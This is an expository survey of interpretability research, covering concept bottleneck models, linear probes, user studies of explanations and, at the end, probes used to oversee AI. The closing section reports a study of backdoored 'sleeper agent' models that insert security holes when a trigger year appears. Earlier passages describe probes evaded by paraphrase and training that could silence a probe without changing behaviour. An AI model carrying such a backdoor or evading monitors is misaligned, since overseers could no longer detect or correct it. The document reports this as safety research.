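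Their own method takes the concepts from a network that already does the task. A sparse autoencoder converts the network's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model that can read images is given ten pictures that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and proposes a name for the feature. It then labels up to 1,000 pictures as containing that concept or not, for about 14 cents per concept. These labels are used to train a new bottleneck on top of the old network.

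De Santis and colleagues limited the models to about five concepts per decision, which restricts leakage. Their method identified 73.7% of birds and 72.2% of everyday objects, compared with 76.7% and 76.2% for the original network. Earlier methods did worse under the same limit. But with ten or more concepts per decision, random words did about as well as real ones on the birds. The concept names are also only guesses about what the features detect, and the step from picture to concept is still a black box.

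### Bottlenecks in language models

Concept bottlenecks are harder to build for language because no short list of concepts covers everything a person might write about. According to *The Illusion of Control* (2026), the concept bottleneck language models of 2025 mostly classified text, and the main one that could generate text was tested on steering only one attribute at a time. Tests that asked for several attributes at once, in combinations absent from training, exposed a failure of control that the single-attribute test had missed.

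The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe drawing over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and placing a bottleneck just before the model's final layer. An extra channel carries information the named concepts miss, and a residual holds whatever remains. The score for each possible next word is the exact sum of the contributions from the concepts, the extra channel and the residual. On standard tests, the model came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The performance penalty from the bottleneck did not grow with scale, and larger versions sent more of each prediction through the concepts.

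That answers the old objection that readable models must be weak, at least at this size, but it doesn't establish that editing the concepts corrects mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom were in danger. The model recognised the danger in 51 of those 144. They then adjusted the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of danger. In the cases written by doctors, the best setting fixed 17 of 85 missed dangers but spoiled 25 of 47 correct warnings. Adjusting random concepts fixed 26 and spoiled 29, so choosing relevant concepts gave no detectable advantage.

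The test was severe. Basu and colleagues call the concepts medical, but Madsen and colleagues describe a general library drawn from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, which may contain no concepts that represent medical emergencies well. Still, an overseer will often be in the same position, facing a mistake that the library's makers did not have in mind.

### Which pile does it belong in?

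A CBM seems to suit oversight interpretability because its internals are readable. But a grant to build one produces a new model and usually reveals nothing about the opaque systems already in use, which worry safety researchers most. Even so, Barez and colleagues include some other kinds of model built to be interpretable in their survey's chapter on extracting features.

The fixed list is also a difficulty because developers can include only concepts that people already know matter, such as "bone spur" in radiology. In a model with a side channel, a failure that nobody has thought of can affect the output without activating any named concept.

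*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect when a CBM's list is missing a concept. In its example, a traveller who believes the Earth is flat expects that getting closer to the North Pole must take him further from the South Pole. If he dives into the ocean, he gets closer to both, a contradiction he can resolve only by adding depth to his concepts. The method looks for similar contradictions between a CBM's concepts and features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network's activations. It may reveal that a concept is missing, but only by examining the kind of opaque representation that the CBM was meant to replace.

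The best argument for counting CBMs as oversight is that they let users correct faults, since finding a fault is of little use if nobody can correct it. An opaque model may need retraining, whereas the user of a CBM can change one number and get a new answer at once. Verghese and colleagues make this case from their first sentence, where they write that high-risk AI needs "meaningful human oversight". One of them has support from DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department. Four months earlier, Espinosa Zarlenga had described the same family of models as a growing branch of explainable AI. Anyone who classified the two papers by their opening lines would put them in different categories, although they share an author, a dataset and much of their mathematics.

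In most of this work, the overseer is a doctor or another expert checking one decision by a specialised model. This is valuable, and it is oversight in the ordinary sense, but it is closer to explainability than to catching an advanced system that misbehaves. Studies with people are needed to test whether these experts catch more errors. Steerling-8B is a more plausible candidate for oversight interpretability, because a developer could in principle suppress a dangerous concept in every conversation. A grant for that purpose could reasonably be classified as oversight interpretability, even though evidence from Basu and colleagues suggests that the technique does not yet work reliably.

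## What does a linear probe reveal about a model?

Unlike a concept bottleneck, which requires training a new model, a linear probe can be used on an existing model without changing it. For example, a researcher can test whether a language model's activations distinguish past tense from present by recording the activations and fitting a small classifier to them. This takes little compute, so probes are popular. They are also easy to over-interpret, because a probe can be very accurate even when the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

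### Fitting the classifier

For the tense example, a researcher might collect 1,000 sentences, label each as past (1) or present (0), and run them through the model with its weights frozen. She records one layer's activation at the last word of each sentence, which gives her 1,000 lists of numbers. The probe turns each list, a, into a probability that the sentence is in the past tense:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

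Training changes only the probe's weights, w, and the constant b. On 800 of the sentences, it looks for the values that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the label. The sum is large when the probe gives the right answers low probabilities. The researcher then tests the finished probe on the 200 sentences she held back.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training has produced w = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and b = 0.1. Then w · a + b = 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and p is 0.75, so the probe classifies the sentence as past tense.

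A CAV is w scaled to length 1. A researcher can use a probe just to compute p for each new sentence, whereas TCAV also tests how sensitive the model's predictions are to the CAV's direction. Probes have the same problem with labels as CAVs, so a "horse" probe may partly detect hay.

### From photographs to grammar to chatbots

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. They attached probes to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and trained each probe to predict the category from one layer. At the input, the probes were wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the deepest layer they probed.

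When a model processes a photograph, a layer can't add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked, but it can make the information easier for a simple classifier to use. A linear probe can therefore be more accurate on a later layer than on an earlier one. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of the picture file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help a person recognize the lion and escape. A probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can read a property from a layer. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the property is absent, since the layer may represent it in a way that a linear classifier can't read.

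Probes could also find faults. Alain and Bengio built a network with 128 layers and a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes revealed that the first half contributed nothing.

Language researchers took up the idea at about the same time. They used probes to test whether a network trained only to translate or to predict words had also learned grammar, such as parts of speech, verb tense and the links between words in a sentence. Barez and colleagues date the height of this work to 2016–2019. Researchers found many properties that probes could detect in language models, and argued about what these findings meant.

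Companies now also run probes on live systems. Google DeepMind uses them in its Gemini chatbot to detect attempted misuse (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the small classifier.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If the tense probe gets 95% of the held-out sentences right, the researcher has good evidence that tense is decodable from the activations. She can't conclude from this result that the model uses tense to choose its next word, or that the probe would also work on poems and contracts.

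| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable | Accuracy on held-out examples, compared with guessing and with what the probe could learn by itself |
| The model uses the property | An intervention on the property that changes the output more than a comparable random change does |
| The finding holds on new kinds of input | Tests on data from other sources, without retraining the probe |

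Philosophers make a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when a network represents something. The activations must carry information about it, and the system must use that information in its task. By this standard, a probe alone can't establish that a model represents tense.

### How much does the probe learn by itself?

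Even decodability is harder to establish than it looks. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Only the probes had been trained, so the improvement didn't come from anything the network had learned.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "adjective" and "singular noun". They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. Because these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising its tag.

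Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They compare a linear probe to a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags, but the second learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. That probe could have memorised the real tags too, though this result doesn't prove that it did. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, which is a lot of memorising for such a simple classifier.

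Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe that relies on memory.

The control has a weakness, because a high control score is not due to the probe alone. A random tag depends on which word it is assigned to, and the activation contains that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

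A control is also useful only if it tests for a shortcut that the probe might take. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the letters in words, omits control tasks because its probes are tested on words that weren't in their training data, so memorising words wouldn't help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses an adapted control task. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a right answer when copied into another run. A probe could do fairly well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning, so the control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. Their AUROC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one) was higher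 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Removing a property and watching the output

A control task can't show whether the model uses the property a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, by removing the property from the activations and checking whether BERT got worse at that task.

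They first trained a linear probe for the property. For a probe with one direction, w, the next step is to subtract the part of every activation that lies along it:

a′ = a − (a · w / ‖w‖²) w

They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They passed the edited activations to BERT's output stage to predict words. Since deleting any direction may do damage, they removed the same number of random directions in a separate run for comparison.

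| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Words right before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT, it replaced small grammatical words with unsuitable ones. In some sentences, "and" became "rotate", "of" became "say" and "a" became "final". Accuracy recovered when they gave the correct parts of speech back and retrained the output stage, which suggests that they had removed little else that mattered. Removing information about where phrases start did no harm, although the probe could find those starts with 85% accuracy.

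In this version of the test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, accuracy was about 57% before any information was removed. Removing information about parts of speech reduced accuracy to 33.3%, while removing information about where phrases start lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much BERT's accuracy fell when the property was removed. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship. But removing phrase information from the last layer did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which is enough to refute the idea that a model must use whatever a probe can decode from that layer. Removing the same information from some of the middle layers reduced accuracy slightly, so BERT may use it there, and it may simply remain in the last layer afterward.

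Many researchers remove only the first probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why this fails. Suppose a layer stores the same fact twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the fact from the second. If the model also relied on the first number, its performance falls sharply even though the information is still there. If it relied on the second, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact.

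Jiang trained small models on tasks such as counting brackets and found that after the deletion, a newly trained probe regained its original accuracy in every case he checked. Repeated removal, as in amnesic probing, gave a very different result from the shortcut. It lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%. Even repeated removal deletes only what a linear probe can read, so a model that performs normally afterwards may still have the information in another form.

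The opposite experiment puts information back. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts containing several examples of a relation between facts, then spoiled the examples so that the model's accuracy fell. Copying about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions of an activation from the run with intact examples into the run with spoiled ones restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying the remaining dimensions restored none. This is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy is, because it identifies a small part of the activation that is enough to change the answer.

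### Truth and toxicity probes

The gap between decodable and used information matters more when the property is truth than when it is the start of a phrase. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether a statement is true. They told the model to answer deceptively and had it mark 1,600 factual statements "True" or "False". They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly a small change in it would affect the answer.

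Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% and removing random ones changed 1%. The 27% is a best case. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the order was the same but the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

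The removals did not make the model more truthful either. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, regardless of whether the statements were true. The probe had found something that influences the model's answers but does not control its honesty.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper separation for toxic language in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the features that contributed to a toxicity probe but not to the next-word prediction lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features that contributed only to the next-word prediction changed the next word every time, while the toxicity score barely changed. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

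The probe's toxicity reading may still be correct. A model may recognise a quoted insult in a harassment report without repeating it, and a probe can detect the insult when the output doesn't reveal it. Even if one word stayed the same, the rest of a long answer might have changed. Both experiments used small models from 2024, so they don't show how closely the information a probe detects matches what today's largest models use.

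### New kinds of input

A held-out test set usually comes from the same collection as the training data, so a probe can pass the test by learning quirks of that collection. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar collections. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, every probe missed more than half of the requests, and one probe on Llama-3.1-70B missed more than 99%.

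Wang and colleagues then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping otherwise the same wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these requests, but passed most of them once they were paraphrased. On the familiar datasets, a program that only counted words and short phrases had done nearly as well as the probes, which suggests that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words more than harm.

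The test was difficult for the probes because each had trained on only one harmful collection and one harmless one, and learning to tell two collections apart is easier than learning to detect harm. More varied training data helps, as Kramár and colleagues found with Gemini, but they also had to redesign their probes to handle long inputs.

A probe can fail on new data even when the model still encodes the information the probe was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. A probe trained separately on each dataset could work well, but one trained on other datasets often did much worse. Correctness was decodable on every dataset, but the direction that encoded it changed between datasets.

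### When prediction is enough

A probe can work as an alarm even if what it detects doesn't cause the model's output, just as a barometer can predict storms without causing them. Barez and colleagues generally warn against drawing causal conclusions from probes, but they argue that a safety filter only has to detect danger and doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter and recommends probes only for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm with interventions. But its concern is finding which parts of a network cause an output, and a probe used as an alarm doesn't have to identify those.

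The defence works if the response to the alarm doesn't depend on the cause. When a Gemini probe's score passes a threshold, the system can block the request or send it to a slower, more careful classifier. Either response makes sense whatever the probe has picked up, as long as the probe is usually right. The probe must therefore be tested on the traffic it will actually meet, including new kinds of input and messages from people trying to evade it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't do much to stop attackers who adapt.

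The defence is weaker once someone acts on the probe's direction. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect a language model's false statements, but pushing activations along the probes' directions corrected none of them. When such a probe flags a statement, the system has to withhold the answer or look up the facts instead. A developer who retrains a model until the probe stops flagging it takes a bigger risk. Palit and colleagues cut a toxicity score by 60% without changing the model's next word, so training could in principle stop the probe from flagging a behaviour without changing the behaviour.

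A probe can predict an attribute accurately without explaining the model's answers. If a dashboard shows a chatbot's user that the model has classified her as poorly educated, she will assume that this affects the answers she gets. The display is misleading unless someone has shown that it does. A safety team that uses the same probe to decide which conversations to inspect doesn't need that evidence, but it needs to know that the probe still works on later conversations.

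Barez and colleagues don't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, because a probe doesn't reveal how the model computes its answer. A grant classifier that required oversight interpretability to be mechanistic would therefore exclude the kind of probe that Google DeepMind already uses as a monitor.

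## Do these methods help the people to whom explanations are shown?

An explanation is useful only if it changes what its reader knows or can do, whereas a probe can usefully warn of problems even if nobody understands the model. Researchers can test an explanation by showing it to people, asking them to predict a model's answers, spot a faulty model or make decisions with a model's help, and comparing their results with those of people who got no explanation. Asking people whether they liked the explanation or trust the model is easier, but their answers poorly predict how well they do on these tests.

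### Predicting the model's answer

The human experiment in the original TCAV paper tested saliency maps, not TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues showed 50 online workers saliency maps of captioned pictures. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how much the image and the caption mattered to the network. The workers correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

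That is good evidence against using saliency maps for this task. But no workers saw the TCAV scores, which the researchers themselves compared with the approximate truth. Two numbers are probably easier to read than a saliency map, but the experiment doesn't show that a non-expert would have drawn the right conclusion from them.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed people explanations that were weighted sums of concepts. In one explanation with 37 concepts, a bed in the photograph added 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracted 1.5. The study used shorter lists and recruited 125 online participants, most with little knowledge of machine learning. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and the ticks determined a score for each of four possible scenes. Ramaswamy and colleagues then checked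 whether the highest-scoring scene was the one the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

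Concepts gave an advantage of at most five percentage points over example pictures and took longer to use. Results varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, so if the groups were of similar size, about 31 people each, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers had picked photographs for which the correct concepts always led to the model's answer, so the errors came from people misjudging what was in the picture.

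When participants could choose between simpler and more accurate explanations, 82% chose one with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose one with 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but the bird models of Koh and colleagues, described earlier, used 112 concepts.

A reader can also understand an explanation and still be misled by it. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could learn each concept, using a score that is high when pictures with the concept rank above those without it. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they were meant to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the concepts in its explanation scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"), with "shower" at 18.8%. A network that recognises bathrooms more easily than showers probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by finding a shower first. The comparison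 is rough because the scene model had its own large training set, but it casts doubt on explanations that look sensible.

Some concept explanations help people predict a model's answers. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people used explanations to infer how a model had classified beer reviews and news articles. They were right 98.3% of the time on beer and 86.7% on news with the paper's new method, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an older concept method. People also did better with the older methods than with no explanation, although they tended to have less confidence in them. The researchers chose the two tasks on which people did worst without help, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

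### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

A model might detect arthritis partly from a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations would reveal such a fault to someone who didn't suspect it. Been Kim, the lead author of the TCAV paper, was a co-author.

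They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were sound, while others relied on an artificial cue that the researchers had added to the training pictures. The researchers warned only one of the two groups that such cues might exist. The table gives the median ratings.

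| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations made people doubt the model more than predictions alone did, but not enough to reject it.

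This is predictable, because TCAV scores only the concepts that someone has thought to test. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a model to estimate age from hand X-rays, using a hospital tag as the shortcut. Its TCAV scores for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine did not differ detectably from those of a sound model. Testing for the tag itself exposed the model's reliance on it. TCAV did not reliably detect a blurred background used as the shortcut, even when the researchers tested for blur.

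*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations of finished models may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score explanation methods for this purpose. A good score would mean that the explanations contain evidence of a fault, but people might still overlook that evidence.

### Making decisions with a concept bottleneck

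Users of a concept bottleneck model can both read and correct its concepts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tried this with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, with help from a model that classified 70% of the photographs correctly. All the participants could see and change the model's concepts, and half also saw saliency maps.

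The doctors were right 78.3% of the time. Those who changed concepts did about as well as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Furby and colleagues had no group working without the model, so the doctors might have done equally well alone. The corrections often made the list of concepts more accurate but generally did not improve the model's diagnosis. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues had found large gains on knee X-rays when they simulated corrections using a dataset's labels, but real doctors' corrections did not produce similar gains in this small test.

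In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. With an accurate model, those who saw concepts made the correct move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), and letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further.

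Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two much larger experiments that included participants who worked without help. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Everyone judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

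| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than without help, and the three didn't differ significantly. For sparrows, only the two groups who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. But neither group did significantly better than people who saw only the answer, so this doesn't prove that the concepts helped. The best groups were only about three points more accurate than the model alone.

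The most encouraging result is for emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the model's concepts but could not change them judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. This result matters more than the overall averages because an explanation is most valuable when the model is wrong, but it only just reached statistical significance.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow results, accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. But the people who used the controls may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference to the email results. That is reasonable, but care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

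The participants mostly changed concepts that the model had got wrong. With sparrows, they changed 33% of these and only 5% of the concepts it had got right. With emails, where the concepts were vaguer, the figures were 22% and 9%. People can therefore make the kind of correction that Koh and colleagues simulated, but they leave most of the errors uncorrected.

### Trust is a different measurement

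Furby and colleagues also asked their participants to rate the explanations on a standard questionnaire, with items such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work". Blackjack players who had the accurate model but no explanations gave an overall score of 0.74 out of 1, the same as some groups that could see and change the concepts. These scores are therefore poor evidence of understanding.

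Trust can even fall as people make better decisions. In the sparrow experiment, people who had changed concepts were more accurate than people who saw only the answer, but they agreed less that the system could outperform a novice (median ratings of 4 and 5, respectively). Seeing the model's mistakes may have taught them when to ignore it. Someone who judged the explanations by trust would have counted this as a failure.

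Surveys about individual concepts are narrower still. *FaCT* (2025) reports one with 38 complete responses. The researchers used examples to explain the difference between interpretable and uninterpretable concepts, then showed participants the ten pictures that most strongly activated each concept. Such a survey can show whether people see a common theme in the pictures, but not whether they understand the model's decisions.

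### A chatbot that shows its picture of the user

Chen and colleagues' dashboard shows chatbot users linear probes' estimates of their age, gender, education and social class. The team trained the probes on 13,900 conversations written by language models, in which the user had an assigned role, such as an older adult or someone with little schooling. The probes were 94–98% accurate on new conversations of the same kind.

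To test whether these attributes affect the chatbot's answers, Chen and colleagues pushed its activations towards opposite categories, such as high and low education, while it answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the right kind of user. It succeeded in 80–93% of cases when the researchers pushed along the directions of the displayed probes, and in 93–100% when they used a second set of probes trained for control. In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights when the researchers set the user's social class to low.

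Each attribute on the dashboard starts as "unknown" and changes to a category with a confidence percentage as the conversation continues. The user can correct an attribute by clicking an arrow, for example to set gender to 100% male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

Nineteen people, 16 of them students or researchers, tried the dashboard. They asked for advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat window, a read-only dashboard and a dashboard with controls. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's readings of users' age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time. Over whole conversations, the readings were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

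The participants liked the dashboard. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their desire to see the readings in future at 6.11 on average and their desire for the controls at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard version again than the ordinary chat. However, seven worried about privacy, and six said the readings could be uncomfortable to see, particularly when wrong.

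Nearly half of the participants also used the dashboard to find biased answers. A man who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his social class to low, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better settings "didn't actually match my profile".

These discoveries are better evidence than the ratings, because the users changed something inside the model and saw the result. They are still anecdotes, and pushing the model's internal state in an arbitrary direction might also have changed an answer. The questionnaire asked whether the answers had changed as users expected, but users had to recall their expectations rather than make predictions beforehand. A stronger test would ask people to predict how altering an attribute will change an answer, and compare those who have used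 the dashboard with those who haven't. Chen and colleagues built the prototype to gather reactions and design ideas, and the study did that well, but it is much weaker evidence that users understood the chatbot better.

### Marking facts that may be invented

Someone reading a chatbot's medical or legal advice may care more about which parts of the answer are false than about what the chatbot has inferred about her. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. The probes score every word or part of a word, and an interface can display the scores as highlighting. Another language model labeled the training data by searching the web for evidence of each item.

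On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine items, the probe caught about 65% of the invented ones, both on general questions and on medical questions unlike those in its training data.

For a long answer with 40 genuine items and 10 invented ones, this would mean highlighting four genuine items and six or seven invented ones, leaving three or four inventions unmarked. A careful reader might look up everything highlighted and catch most of the errors. Another might take the unmarked items to be true and end up worse off than with no highlighting. The paper's main experiments don't show which response is more common, because they compare the probe's scores with labels and don't involve readers.

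The labels contain errors too. When the team planted false facts in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system missed about 19% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged items. The method can also miss a false statement that connects two real things, such as a claim that a real judge heard a real case when she did not. Obeso and colleagues say the probes are not reliable enough for production use. When they made the model decline to answer whenever the score was high, reducing false answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

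### Audiences that researchers name but don't test

Researchers often haven't tested these methods on the users they name, though nearly all of this work could be called "user-facing". Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for people with little expertise in machine learning, and their paper reports one doctor's reaction to it. Koh and colleagues proposed that doctors could correct a bottleneck model, but tested this with labels from a dataset instead of doctors. Obeso and colleagues begin their paper with medical consultations and legal advice, but evaluate the detector itself rather than its effect on users. Bogani and colleagues found that most user studies of concept-based explanations did not measure how well people and the model performed together.

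A grant for an untested method can still count as explainability, because the category depends on the research's purpose, not its success. Total spending on explainability therefore shows how much funders spend trying to make models understandable to people, but it is weak evidence of how many people understand them better as a result.

Research for a lay audience can also have a safety motive. The chatbot dashboard had support from OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge grants from both NSF and Open Philanthropy for a paper about what ordinary people can understand. A plan to recruit dermatologists and measure their diagnoses with and without the explanation would be much better evidence that research is for dermatologists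 than a mention of "users" in the abstract.

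## Do these methods help to oversee advanced AI?

A monitor for developers has to be right often enough to justify the cost of running it, including on inputs its makers never tried, but it doesn't have to make sense to a patient or a loan applicant. Researchers have built probes to detect hidden triggers in models, deception, conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, and attempts to misuse a chatbot. The evidence is strongest for misuse and weakest for deception, which ordinary testing is least likely to reveal.

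### Catching a planted trigger

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. The main model in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted easily overlooked security holes when the year was given as 2024.

The team built a probe from just two short texts. In both, a person asks whether the model is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded a middle layer's activation at the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text. They then subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction in activation space, and measured how far the activation for each new prompt lay along it.

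Neither text mentioned code or years, and the team read the model's activations before it had written anything. Even so, the probe separated prompts that would lead to sabotaged code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and kinds of bad behaviour. The probe's direction did not separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without the sleeper training, which is the desired result.

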